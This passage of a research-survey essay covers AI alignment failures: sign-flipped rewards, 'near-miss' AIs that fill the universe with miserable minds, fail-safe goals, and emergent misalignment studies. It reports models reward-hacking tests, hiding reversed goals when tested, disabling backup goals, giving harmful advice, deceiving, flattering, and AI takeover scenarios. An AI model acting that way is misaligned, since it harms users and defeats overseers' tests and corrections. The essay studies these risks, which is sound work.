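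The same participant expected that reversing the reward of a model that writes software would produce garbage code, which would be mostly harmless. That should happen if the penalty is reversed too. But if the penalty still works, the model should write fluent code of the kind that reviewers scored lowest. If reviewers had marked down security holes, for example, the model would write working programs full of them.

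Others doubted that people would notice in time. One argued that with a large enough computer cluster, somebody could make a faulty change to the code, take a short break and come back to find the training run finished. Companies have careful developers, automated tests and sanity checks, but each fails sometimes, and disasters happen when they all fail together. Anirandis replied that a system doing the exact opposite of what its developers want is easier to spot than most faults, and that the GPT-2 team could have been more careful.

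Anirandis eventually concluded that developers would probably notice a reversal before releasing an AI, and became more worried about one that happened afterwards. In an example the pseudonymous writer Gwern had given, a programmer changes the meaning of a true-or-false setting in a database but doesn't update every program that reads it, so an AI that is still learning while in use begins to worsen what it was meant to improve. Tests before release couldn't catch the error because it wouldn't exist yet.

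Another participant thought training was the more dangerous period, because that is when an AI learns fastest, has the most computing power and first becomes capable of serious harm. They also expected runs to continue overnight, because computing time is too expensive to waste. But they did not think the researchers' sleeping during the GPT-2 run showed much about how OpenAI would supervise a more dangerous system, since the risk from GPT-2 was low.

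Testing also becomes less reliable if an AI can tell when it is being tested. One participant said it would be very bad news if an AI appeared to "self-align" regardless of the sign of its utility function. The AI might have recognized the test and be hiding a reversed goal from people who would correct it.

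## An AI that fills the universe with badly made minds

Even without a sign flip that turns good into bad, an AI could cause suffering on a vast scale. In his near-miss essay on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik calls one such scenario *MisconfiguredMinds*. People ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with as many happy creatures as possible. The AI tries, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly off, so the brains it builds are a little abnormal and suffer from depression, anxiety, schizophrenia or other severe mental illnesses. The AI keeps making them because they count as happy by its own measure.

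Gloor describes much the same future under the name "miserable creatures". The AI's goal contains a description of human-like beings and of conditions meant to be good for them. The AI aims to create as many of these beings as possible, but programming mistakes, loopholes or side effects make the conditions bad for them. Gloor also considers an AI that has the right values concerning minds but reasons badly about probability, decisions or what the world contains. For example, it might have a correct concept of happiness but a mistaken theory of which brains feel it.

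Gloor distinguishes these failures from cases where developers get exactly the AI they wanted, but what they wanted was the problem. If they told an AI to give every living person a galaxy to rule without restrictions, some of the rulers would be sadists. The outcome could be terrible even though the AI had followed its instructions correctly.

### How a small error makes a miserable population

An AI that maximizes something has no reason to spend resources on anything its goal leaves out. Suppose the AI that maximizes N + 10W′, where W′ is its faulty measure of welfare, has a W′ that doesn't register anxiety. If protecting each mind from chronic anxiety takes 1 percent of the resources that the mind needs, the AI skips the protection, though it has no hostility toward the minds. It can then make about ten million more minds for every billion it could have made with the protection.

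Small versions of this already happen. Some Buddhists free captive animals as an act of mercy, which has created a trade in animals for release. Hunters trap birds, sellers keep them in terrible conditions, and hunters often catch them again after their release. These birds would be better off if nobody cared about freeing them. Tomasik presumes that human concern for animals still prevents more suffering than it causes.

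MisconfiguredMinds would contain far less suffering per mind than SignFlip, because the AI isn't trying to cause any. A simple model shows how large the gap could be. Suppose the AI can choose among a million designs for a mind, and the real welfare of these designs follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. A reversed AI picks the design with the lowest welfare, which will be about 4.9 standard deviations below the average. The AI with the faulty measure picks the design that scores highest on that measure. If the scores also follow a bell curve, and their correlation with real welfare is *c*, the expected welfare of the chosen design is

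average welfare + *c* × 0.49.

| How well the AI's measure tracks real welfare | Result if the average design has a welfare of 0 | Result if the average is −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly (*c* = 1) | +0.49 | +0.19 |
| Loosely (*c* = 0.5) | +0.24 | −0.06 |
| Not at all (*c* = 0) | 0 | −0.30 |
| In reverse (*c* = −1) | −0.49 | −0.79 |

In the model, an imperfect measure of welfare is also not enough by itself to produce misery, because even a loose measure leads the AI to a better design than the average one. The result is bad only if most of the designs the AI considers are miserable, or if the measure stops tracking welfare among the unusual designs that score highest. Smiles and reports of contentment, for example, are a fair guide to happiness in humans, but among a million artificial designs, the highest score may go to a mind that smiles constantly because of how the AI wired its face.

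What people value affects how many minds suffer if the AI gets welfare wrong. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion. Tomasik offers a crude illustration in which the computing power needed to simulate a brain is proportional to its number of neurons, so an AI could run 28 cows in place of one human. Someone who gives a cow's welfare a tenth of the weight of a human's would then see 2.8 times as much suffering in a universe of miserable cows as in one of miserable humans. Similarly, an AI that counts digital minds could probably make many more minds than one that counts only biological ones.

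The moral theories that are safest here differ from those that are safest against a sign flip. A negative utilitarian AI would never try to fill the universe with happy minds, so it couldn't make them badly. An AI that values only happiness, the safest kind if the sign of its goal flips, would build as many minds as possible, and all of them could be miserable if its idea of happiness were faulty.

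### Is human value fragile?

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that small mistakes can have large effects, because human values have many parts and losing just one can leave the future almost worthless. A civilization that never got bored might replay its single best experience forever. One that didn't care about contact with reality might spend eternity in machines that supply pleasant illusions. If an AI left out consciousness, the universe could be full of activity with nobody to enjoy it.

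Yudkowsky thinks that at least some parts of human value combine like numbers multiplied together rather than added. Losing one of ten equal parts of a sum removes a tenth of the total, but setting one of ten multiplied numbers to zero makes the whole product zero.

But a product of numbers between 0 and 1 can't be negative, and none of Yudkowsky's three futures contains much suffering. Fragility in this sense explains how a near miss could be as worthless as a universe of paperclips. A near miss could be worse only if one of the parts can go below zero, as welfare can. Suppose a future's value is its richness, from 0 to 1, multiplied by its average welfare, from −1 to +1. A future with perfect welfare but no richness is worth 0. If average welfare is −0.5, a future with half the possible richness is worth −0.25 and one with full richness is worth −0.5, so when welfare is negative, getting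 everything else right makes the future worse.

Someone can therefore expect the future to fall far short of its potential value without expecting it to contain much suffering. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, William MacAskill puts the chance of surviving this century above 80 percent but expects a surviving civilization to achieve less than 10 percent of the value of the best feasible futures. That would be an enormous loss by most people's values, but it could be no loss at all to someone who cares only about preventing suffering.

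Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, has objected that Yudkowsky's examples are quite specific ways that values could differ slightly. Deleting consciousness from a list of values changes only one item, but the change is very large. An AI that learns from millions of examples might instead get many things a little wrong. Image generators, which learned to draw faces from examples, don't usually leave out the nose. But for a while they drew excellent faces while giving hands six fingers, so a system that learns from examples can also make a glaring mistake in one place.

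Fragility also depends on how hard the AI pursues its goal. An assistant with a slightly wrong idea of helpfulness behaves almost like a good one when choosing between two ways to answer a question. It has more room to go wrong when it can choose among a million designs for a mind. Some goals also take little effort to achieve. An AI whose goal is to have at least one paperclip can make one and leave everything else alone.

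People's values also differ slightly from one another. If every small difference in values ruined the future, each of us should expect almost anyone else's ideal future to be nearly worthless. That seems too pessimistic, but it is untested, because nobody has had the power to shape a whole universe according to their values.

In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, from the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that skilled designers could in principle build an AI with some tolerance for error in its alignment, but they doubt that today's developers know how. An AI might act nicely 95 percent of the time for reasons that won't lead to a good outcome once it is powerful. It might be polite because politeness earned reward in training, and stop when it no longer needs anyone's approval. Its good behavior now therefore doesn't show how close its goals are to human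 values. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect many critical differences between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first ones powerful enough to take control.

In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Joe Carlsmith discusses Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that the strange drives an AI picks up in training will lead to catastrophe once it is more powerful or in an unfamiliar situation. Carlsmith thinks the argument has real force but finds it less worrying than they do, especially for AIs of intermediate ability, which people could use to make later systems safer.

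### The near-miss risk curve

If near misses are worse than a paperclip maximizer, progress in alignment could make things worse before it makes them better. Tomasik compares this to the Laffer curve, on which a government raises no revenue at a tax rate of 0 or 100 percent and the most somewhere in between. The risk of a near miss is practically zero with no alignment research, because the AI's goals have nothing to do with human values, and zero with perfect research, because the AI shares human values exactly. Between these extremes, the risk rises to a peak and then falls.

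Tomasik gives no numbers, but a simple model produces the same pattern. An aligned AI has to care about minds and understand what is good for them. Suppose research gives developers a chance *a* of achieving each, independently of the other. If the AI doesn't care about minds, it is indifferent. If it cares about them but misunderstands what is good for them, the result is a near miss, with probability *a*(1 − *a*). The last column uses the values from the N + 10W example: +11 billion for success, 0 for indifference and −4 billion for a near miss.

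| Chance *a* | Indifferent AI | Near miss | Success | Expected value by V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 90% | 9% | 1% | −0.25 billion |
| 25% | 75% | 19% | 6% | −0.06 billion |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | +1.75 billion |
| 90% | 10% | 9% | 81% | +8.55 billion |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | +11 billion |

The near-miss risk peaks when *a* is 50 percent, but the expected value starts to rise when *a* is about 13 percent. Someone who considers the near miss ten times as bad, at −40 billion, would see progress as harmful until *a* reached about 39 percent. For someone who gives happiness no weight, the expected value starts to rise only at 50 percent. So in this model, nobody with any of these moral views should want less alignment research once *a* is above 50 percent.

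Other assumptions would move these points. If understanding welfare is much harder than getting an AI to care about minds, and has a probability of only *a*³, the near-miss risk peaks at 47 percent when *a* is about 63 percent. If an indifferent AI also causes suffering through its workers and simulations, progress becomes worthwhile earlier. If an indifferent AI causes more suffering than a near miss would, progress never increases suffering, as long as a successful AI causes less than either.

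Nobody has measured where we are on the curve. If MIRI is right that developers can't yet give an AI a goal they choose, we are near the left end, where the near-miss risk is low but progress may raise it. Language models are a reason to place us further to the right. They learn a lot about human feelings from human writing, and developers train them to be helpful and kind, so getting an AI to aim at something connected with people looks easier than it did when Gloor wrote in 2016.

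The kinds of mistakes models make could provide more evidence. Suppose a model can't fix a faulty program, so it makes the program stop early in a way that counts as passing the tests. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, and it suggests the model aims at a score, which has nothing to do with anyone's welfare. A model that flatters users or encourages them to depend on it looks more like a near miss, because it has learned a distorted version of caring for people. If distorted care became more common than reward hacking as models improved, that would suggest near-miss risk was rising. Even then, a model's behavior in conversation is weak evidence of what an AI would build if it had the resources of a galaxy.

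The kind of research people do may matter more than the amount. Suppose both chances in the model are 50 percent, so the near-miss risk is 25 percent. Raising only the chance that the AI cares about minds to 60 percent increases that risk to 30 percent. Raising only the chance that it understands their welfare to 60 percent reduces the risk to 20 percent. Either change raises the chance of success to 30 percent. Tomasik therefore expects research on avoiding near misses to do more good than changing the total amount of alignment research. Gloor writes that the Center on Long-Term Risk first focused on whether AI safety as a whole was good for reducing suffering, but later came to think this question might be less important because the field is so broad.

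### Near miss against wide miss

Tomasik doubts that near misses are worse than indifferent AIs overall, let alone in every case. An AI that misunderstands happiness may still understand agony. It might fill the universe with depressed minds but avoid creating any that are eaten alive by predators or tortured. An indifferent AI would simulate both kinds of suffering if doing so were useful. If being eaten alive is more than 100 times as bad as depression, ten million simulated animals being eaten alive are worse than a billion depressed minds.

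A near-miss AI might also misunderstand sentience and build far fewer sentient minds than people would have wanted. Tomasik thinks such an AI could cause less suffering than a fully aligned one, because human values include some cruel impulses and an aligned AI would act on them.

A few extreme cases could account for most of the total harm from near misses, however, so the average near miss may be a poor guide to that total. Suppose one near miss in a thousand resembles SignFlip, and its suffering is a thousand times as bad as that of an ordinary near miss. That one case would contribute slightly more than the other 999 combined. Tomasik thinks that cases like SignFlip, even if very unlikely, could make near misses especially dangerous, but has no firm opinion on whether they do. MisconfiguredMinds may therefore be a smaller part of the worry than SignFlip, even though it is more realistic.

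### Is there a band of almost-alignment?

How likely near misses are depends on how alignment usually fails. Two commenters argued about this under *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future*, an online essay about whether a future in which humanity survives would be a utopia or a dystopia. One, who pictured alignment as a peak surrounded by a deep pit, expected that if humanity didn't go extinct, the most likely outcome was a single dominant AI that had narrowly missed alignment and caused a great deal of suffering.

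The other participant thought that failed alignment typically ends in extinction. An AI might pursue a stand-in for what people want, such as keeping its reward signal switched on. Or an unintended goal-seeking process might arise inside the AI and take control, with its own completely alien goals. In either case the universe probably ends up without people, because "person" is a complicated concept and neither kind of goal is firmly tied to it.

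The first participant replied that these outcomes were beside the point, since the question was what happens if people survive. The skeptic answered with Bayes' theorem. Let *p* be the probability that the AI is aligned, in which case people certainly survive, and let *s* be the probability that they survive a misaligned AI. Given that people survive, the probability that the AI is misaligned is

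*s*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*s*(1 − *p*) + *p*].

The skeptic considered *s* very small and *p* "not that low", so most futures with survivors should have an aligned AI. Neither participant gave numbers, but the table shows how much this conclusion depends on the values of *s* and *p*.

| Chance of alignment (*p*) | Misaligned, given survival, if *s* = 5% | Misaligned, given survival, if *s* = 75% |
|---|---|---|
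| 50% | 5% | 43% |
| 30% | 10% | 64% |
| 1% | 83% | 99% |

The reply to this argument was that both estimates are wrong, because full alignment is extremely unlikely and partial misalignment could easily leave people alive. Human values have many aspects, and missing one or two could be enough to make life bad. For example, if an AI has a 90 percent chance of capturing each of 20 aspects, it captures all of them only 12 percent of the time and misses exactly one or two about 55 percent of the time. But this calculation assumes that the errors are independent. An AI that understands 19 aspects of human value may well have learned them in a way that also gives it the twentieth, which would make near misses less likely.

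The 75 percent column comes from Redwood Research's more recent *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, in which Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AIs would cause human extinction about 25 percent of the time and kill about half of all people on average. Like Christiano, Greenblatt thinks very slight concern could be enough for AIs to keep people alive, and adds that someone else who cared might offer the AIs something in return. If Greenblatt is right, the skeptic's argument works only if the chance of full alignment is above about 43 percent. Below that, most futures with survivors have a misaligned AI.

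People could survive under a misaligned AI without being miserable, though. An AI that keeps a few billion people in comfortable shelters and turns the rest of the universe into computers may be a tragedy by human values without causing much suffering. With *p* at 30 percent and *s* at 75 percent, 64 percent of futures with survivors have a misaligned AI, but if only a tenth of those are miserable, they make up about 6 percent of futures with survivors. The argument of the participant who expected a near miss requires misery to be common in futures where a misaligned AI spares people, which doesn't follow from the theorem.

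Extinction doesn't rule out a near miss either. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds could kill everyone alive today and use Earth to build minds it considers happier. Greenblatt's estimate of extinction explicitly excludes human-like beings that an AI creates later. Human survival is therefore a poor test for the scenarios that Tomasik and Gloor describe, but both sides of the exchange relied on it.

Greenblatt considers the possibility that AIs acquire motives about people because people are so prominent in their training. Such motives could lead to somewhat negative futures, though probably far less bad than ones an AI had optimized for suffering. Greenblatt thinks it unlikely that AIs would want to kill most people, partly because on reflection they would probably prefer a less specific goal than one about the humans now alive. One reader suggested that an AI that takes over with some remnant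 of human-related goals would, 99 percent of the time, simulate crude humans who praise its work all day, though the reader admitted the figure was made up. That would be a near miss, but how good or bad it would be depends on whether the simulated humans feel anything and whether they enjoy praising the AI's work.

### Making failure less harmful

Gloor argues that people who want to prevent suffering should look for "fail-safe" measures, which limit the suffering an AI causes if attempts to control it fail. Avoiding the worst outcomes may be easier than getting everything right, and people with very different values could support it. For near misses, Gloor mainly proposes solving the problems behind the worst ones first, so that later progress in alignment is less likely to produce them. Researchers would compare ways of giving an AI its values by how bad the result would be if each one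 failed at its weakest point. They might find that writing down a goal is more dangerous than having the AI work out what people would want after careful thought, or the reverse. Gloor also asks whether *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, would reduce the risk of astronomical suffering.

A *backup goal* is a simpler, less ambitious goal that takes over if the AI's main goal fails certain safety tests. An AI about to create a billion minds could compare several independent measures of welfare and build nothing if they disagreed. According to Gloor, it is hard to choose tests that people with different values can accept and to make sure the backup takes over at the right time. The tests also have to be independent of the main goal, because an AI that used W′ to check its own work would approve of the miserable minds it made. Like the decoy term in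 Yudkowsky's patch, a backup may not remain in place if the AI can modify itself. Switching to the backup is usually a loss by the standards of the main goal, so the AI has a reason to disable it.

Gloor expects such safety nets to be easiest to introduce where near misses are the danger, because developers who try to align an AI already know about the risks. For developers who take no precautions, Gloor suggests *dummy goals* for early experiments. A dummy goal should be easy to program, be interesting enough to let researchers measure progress, and lead to a decent outcome in the unlikely event that the AI suddenly becomes superintelligent. Solving a fixed set of puzzles might qualify, although the AI would need some limit on what it did to protect its solutions. The idea suits AIs that start with a goal and no knowledge of people, but it is harder to apply to language models, which already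 know a lot about people when reward training begins.

Gloor would also direct safety work to the types of AI whose failures would be worst. If scientists learn to copy human brains in software before they build advanced AI by other means, later AIs may imitate the brain and have more human-like values, which would make near misses more likely. This safety work would have to avoid speeding up the development of dangerous AI.

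A newer proposal, Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* (2026), applies the fail-safe idea to reward hacking. Reinforcement learning sometimes rewards cheating, and a model that learns to cheat may also pick up worse motives, such as a desire for power. Developers would prepare a harmless motive before reinforcement learning begins, in the hope that training strengthens this motive whenever the model cheats. The proposal compares this motive to a dam's spillway, which lets excess water out through a safe channel so it doesn't pour over the top and destroy the dam.

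The harmless motive is a desire to score well on the current task, by whatever standard the developers describe. It should be easy to satisfy and stay the same unless developers change it. The model should also believe what developers tell it about its score. During training, a model that couldn't fix a program might cheat on the tests to get the maximum score. After release, developers would tell it that it gets the maximum score whatever it does, as long as it does nothing dangerous. It would then gain nothing by cheating, so it would act on its other motives. Ideally, it would try to fix the program and say so if it failed.

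Redwood Research regards this as a second layer of protection alongside *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell a model during training that cheating is acceptable there, so that it doesn't associate cheating with being bad. Models trained that way have still shown some unwanted behavior. But a spillway motive could make cheating more common during training, or displace the good motives that are supposed to take over after release. The model might also use skills it learned in pursuit of a score only when there is a score to earn. And some cheating may be a reflex, which satisfying the motive wouldn't stop. Redwood was still running its first experiments when it published the proposal.

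The spillway would help against near misses mainly by changing what kind of failure is likely. An AI that cares only about its score on the current task has no use for a universe of minds. It also has less use for spare resources than a paperclip protector, since its concern ends with the task. But its other motives could still cause a near miss. Once its desire for a score is satisfied, the AI acts on whatever concern for people it has, and the spillway doesn't correct any faulty idea of happiness in that concern.

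## Language models that turn malicious after narrow training

The spillway proposal rests on the worry that learning one bad habit may lead a model to pick up worse ones. In early 2025, researchers from Truthful AI, the Center on Long-Term Risk and several universities found an example by accident when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model also began to praise Nazis, recommend crimes and tell people that AIs should enslave humanity. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, describes the experiments.

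### The insecure-code experiment

The team *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples, in this case 6,000. In each one, a user asked for coding help, and the answer was code with a security hole and no comment or warning. The original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, but the fine-tuned model did so more than 80 percent of the time.

The team then asked eight open-ended questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o also judged the answers, scoring each from 0 to 100 for harm and for coherence, and the team discarded incoherent ones. The original model never gave misaligned answers, while the fine-tuned model did about 20 percent of the time. It suggested that a bored user look for expired medicines and take enough to feel woozy, and it advised a user who was fed up with their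 husband to hire a hitman.

The newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50 percent of the time after the same training, while weaker models gave hardly any. The rate also depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that GPT-4o's rate was only 6 percent on 48 further questions the team had preregistered.

Control experiments narrowed down the cause. One model was trained on secure code and another on examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests (*jailbreak* fine-tuning). Neither became broadly malicious. The jailbroken model helped people who asked for something harmful, whereas the insecure-code model usually refused such requests but gave harmful advice to people who hadn't asked for it.

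The third control was trained on the same insecure code, but the users in its training data had asked for it, for example for educational purposes. It didn't become broadly malicious either. Since the code was the same in both cases, Betley and colleagues suggest that the difference came from the intention the answers seemed to reveal.

A second dataset contained number sequences rather than code or advice. To make it, the team told GPT-4o to be evil and misaligned and had it continue sequences of numbers. Numbers such as 666 and 911 were common in the resulting 14,927 sequences. The team then removed the instruction and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4o on the sequences. This copy also gave misaligned answers, most often when a question's format resembled the training data. Copies trained on numbers from an ordinary or a helpful GPT-4o gave almost none.

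The effect clearly doesn't require the safety training that companies add at the end. To test whether that training makes models fragile in this way, the team used a *base model*, which has only learned to predict text. After training on insecure code, the base model answered every question with code, so the team placed the questions inside a small web application and looked for malice in the text the application would display. The base model gave misaligned answers at a high rate, higher than the version with the usual later training. This comparison is rough, because a program that displays the words "join my cult" could count as insecure code or as malice.

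### Why the answers look hostile

The fine-tuned GPT-4o recommends harm that serves no further purpose and says openly that humans should be slaves. A paperclip maximizer, by contrast, would gain nothing from making a bored user ill, and if it did want to harm people, it would have good reason to hide this.

Research on misalignment had concentrated on AIs that would harm people as a means to something else, such as their own survival. But some of these answers expressed pleasure in human suffering, which one of the journal's referees, in the published *Peer Review File*, called an understudied and perhaps new kind of misalignment. It would count as a hostile goal, if the model has goals at all.

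In their reply, Betley and colleagues agreed that the models often seem to misbehave for the sake of misbehaving, but didn't want to draw a strong conclusion. In one of their tests, it made no important difference whether a prompt offered the model points or threatened to take them away. They therefore claim only that the models behave badly, not that they have bad goals.

Some of the hostility may also be a matter of tone. The reply lists the five internal features that, according to researchers at OpenAI, most strongly steer emergent misalignment. One is a "toxic persona", but the other four relate to sarcasm or satire. Someone who says sarcastically that nobody needs a life jacket isn't expressing a wish for anyone to drown, but the remark is just as dangerous as malicious advice to a person who takes it seriously.

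### A character the model already knows

The leading explanation is that training shifts the model toward a malicious character it can already imitate. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, develops this idea. To predict text well, a language model has to learn how a wide range of people and fictional characters think and talk. Later training picks out and refines one character, the helpful Assistant. Each new training example is then evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

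An invented example shows how quickly such evidence could add up. Suppose the model assigns some probability to each of three possible characters that differ in how often they would write code with a security hole and not mention it.

| Character | Probability before training | How often it writes the hole | After one example | After three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 97% | 1% | 39% | 0.01% |
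| Careless | 2% | 30% | 24% | 7% |
| Malicious | 1% | 90% | 36% | 93% |

We get the last two columns by multiplying each starting probability by the chance that the character writes the security hole, once per example, and then rescaling the results to add up to 100 percent. If the user has asked for insecure code to teach a class, all three characters might write it 90 percent of the time. The examples then don't help tell the characters apart, so the probabilities stay at 97, 2 and 1 percent. This would explain the result of the third control experiment and why inoculation prompting works.

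Real models change less completely than this calculation predicts. After 6,000 examples, it assigns almost all the probability to the malicious character, yet GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers to most of the eight questions. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI assistant's behavior their model explains.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers Wang et al. (2026) compared models before and after harmful training using a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. They found that the toxic persona feature most strongly controlled emergent misalignment and could be used to predict which models would show it.

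Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, adjusted individual features in four openly available models. These adjustments made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and people doing harm.

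Models seem to learn such traits very early. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds internal directions that correspond to character traits in the model OLMo-3 after only 0.22 percent of its initial training. Later training changed how the traits were expressed but did not erase the directions. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) proposes that personas are stable regions in a space of possible characters, and notes that the "evil" persona repeatedly appears without being requested.

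### Removing the persona and adding it

Nadaf tested the explanation more directly in July 2026, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. To locate the persona before any harmful training, Nadaf first had the model read the same text twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the text was identical, any difference in the model's internal activity had to come from how it represented the speaker.

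These differences lay mostly along a few directions in the model's 5,120-dimensional internal state. The directions for four unrelated subjects, including code, overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions. Nadaf calls the shared part a persona *subspace*.

The next step was to remove it during harmful training. Let h be the model's internal state at some point, written as a list of numbers, and let u be one of the persona directions, scaled to length one. Replacing h with

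h − (h · u)u

deletes whatever part of h lies along u and leaves the rest alone. With this correction in place throughout training, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. Deleting the same number of random directions made no difference.

Nadaf also did the reverse, adding the persona directions to a copy of the model that had no harmful training. The copy gave misaligned answers more often as the addition was strengthened, up to 45.4 percent of the time. A random addition of the same size had no such effect.

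The main weakness is that the correction also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. It may have prevented broad misalignment only by blocking the training. The experiment that adds the persona doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that the subspace can produce misalignment.

Nadaf also failed to reproduce one of the original control results. Models trained on insecure code that users had asked for gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 percent for models trained on unexplained insecure code, so the stated purpose, if anything, increased misalignment. Nadaf did find the expected difference in the first step of training, but it was small. All these results come from one fairly small model.

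Another of Nadaf's findings fits the persona explanation better. Dividing a fixed amount of bad data among four subjects caused more broad misalignment than the combined effects of training on each subject would explain. Someone who gives bad advice about everything is more likely to mean harm than someone who gives bad advice only about medicine, who may just be ignorant of the subject.

### Why the general lesson is easier to learn

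A model could do equally well in training by learning to give harmful advice only about, say, money. Soligo and colleagues compared this narrow solution with general malice and found the general solution much easier to reach, by measures of both efficiency and stability, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). On the persona account, this could be because a malicious character is already available to the model, while one who is malicious only about money would have to be constructed.

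Zhang and colleagues looked for training schedules that would lead to the narrow solution. They varied how fast the model learned and sometimes restarted the schedule partway through, but no schedule taught the task equally well and left the model clearly better behaved elsewhere. In most cases, the better a model had learned the harmful examples, the more misaligned it became.

In another experiment, models trained on the most downvoted answers that people had written on a chemistry forum became broadly misaligned. Models trained on the most upvoted answers did too, to a lesser degree. Popular expert answers are hardly evidence of a malicious author, so part of the effect may come from models losing some of their earlier safety training whenever they learn something new.

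These experiments show that goals, or at least behaviors, can be close together in design space but favor very different outcomes. Training on a few thousand examples can turn a helpful model into one that wants people enslaved, or at least talks as if it does. The change leaves the model's skills mostly intact, as the GPT-2 bug did. But that bug reversed the reward by mistake, whereas here the training worked as the researchers intended and its effects then spread to the model's other behavior.

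### How robust is the effect?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona explanation. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, they argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization from training data. They used the original model's internal activity to measure each test question's distance from the training examples, with a smaller distance meaning greater similarity. After training, the model tended to give more harmful answers to questions closer to the training examples. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

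The format of the data also had a large effect. Rewriting bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, reduced the misalignment rate by about half on average, even though the content stayed the same. Removing an internal direction for misalignment found with one dataset did not always reduce misalignment in a model trained on another. When Li and colleagues took a model trained on bad medical advice and removed its own misalignment direction, its misalignment rate fell from 4.5 to 1.3 percent. When they instead removed the direction they had found in a model trained on insecure code, the rate rose to 15.3 percent.

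Li and colleagues then compared these models with ones they had simply told to be evil. The evil prompt made the models more harmful on average, but their harmfulness had almost no overall correlation with distance from the training data. Li and colleagues conclude that harmful training doesn't give a model a general evil persona. However, the correlation under the evil prompt varied widely between models, from −0.66 in one to +0.69 in another. Defenders of the persona account could also reply that a model may adopt a character more fully in some situations than in others. Still, the results make it hard to believe that training causes a single change that works the same way in every model.

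In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested how lasting the effect is by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on alternating rounds of bad and good financial advice. At first, about 40 good examples seemed enough to undo the misalignment, and the model then stayed aligned through another round of bad advice.

But Rao and colleagues then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once they matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and a realigned model could become misaligned again. They conclude that the effect is real but brittle, since something as superficial as answer length can decide how a model turns out. This sensitivity to length also weakens the evidence that misalignment is easy to reverse.

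Wang et al. also restored alignment quickly, using a few hundred harmless examples. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) finds that misaligned models describe themselves as more harmful, and that these self-descriptions revert after corrective training.

A repair may only hide the problem, though. According to Qureshi's summary of an interview with Owain Evans, who supervised the original work, models that look almost fully aligned after such repairs can misbehave again when a prompt resembles the harmful training. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on harmful seafood recipes mixed with normal recipes. It behaved well in general but became misaligned whenever someone mentioned the sea, even in conversations unrelated to food. Developers who didn't know about the recipes would be unlikely to test for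 this.

### Different kinds of misalignment

A misalignment rate measures how often a model gives bad answers, but not what is bad about them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test that measures eight behaviors separately, using 3,202 items. The test excludes items from the subject a model was trained on. The team applied the test to eight models and 13 harmful datasets.

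For each behavior, let *b* be how often the model shows it before training and *a* how often it shows it afterwards. The test reports the shift as a share of the room left for getting worse:

(*a* − *b*) ÷ (1 − *b*).

For example, if deception rises from 60 to 80 percent of answers, the shift is 0.5. The table gives average shifts for five of the eight models.

| Model | All behaviors | Deception | Anti-human sentiment | Flattery and agreement |
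|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Only some of this is hostility. Gemma-4-31B became much more deceptive but hardly more hostile to humans. A model may deceive or flatter people for many reasons, and flattery in particular looks more like a near miss than malice. The deception scores should also be interpreted cautiously, because the models already gave deceptive answers 46 to 70 percent of the time before training, which left less room for them to get worse.

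Models with the same overall rate on the original eight questions can also misbehave in different ways. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68 percent differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behavior. Domingues and colleagues' eight models averaged zero on the original questions after fine-tuning on the insecure-code dataset, but the fine-tuning still increased discrimination by 0.18.

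Susceptibility had no clear relation to model size. The two newest models were the least affected, which may mean developers have become better at preventing the problem. However, Domingues and colleagues suspect that the training method couldn't reach most of Qwen3.8-27B, because it adjusted attention in only 16 of the model's 64 layers. Ministral-3-14B, the most affected of the eight, also lost almost 7 percentage points on ability tests, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence.

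### Why this is not a maximizer of −V

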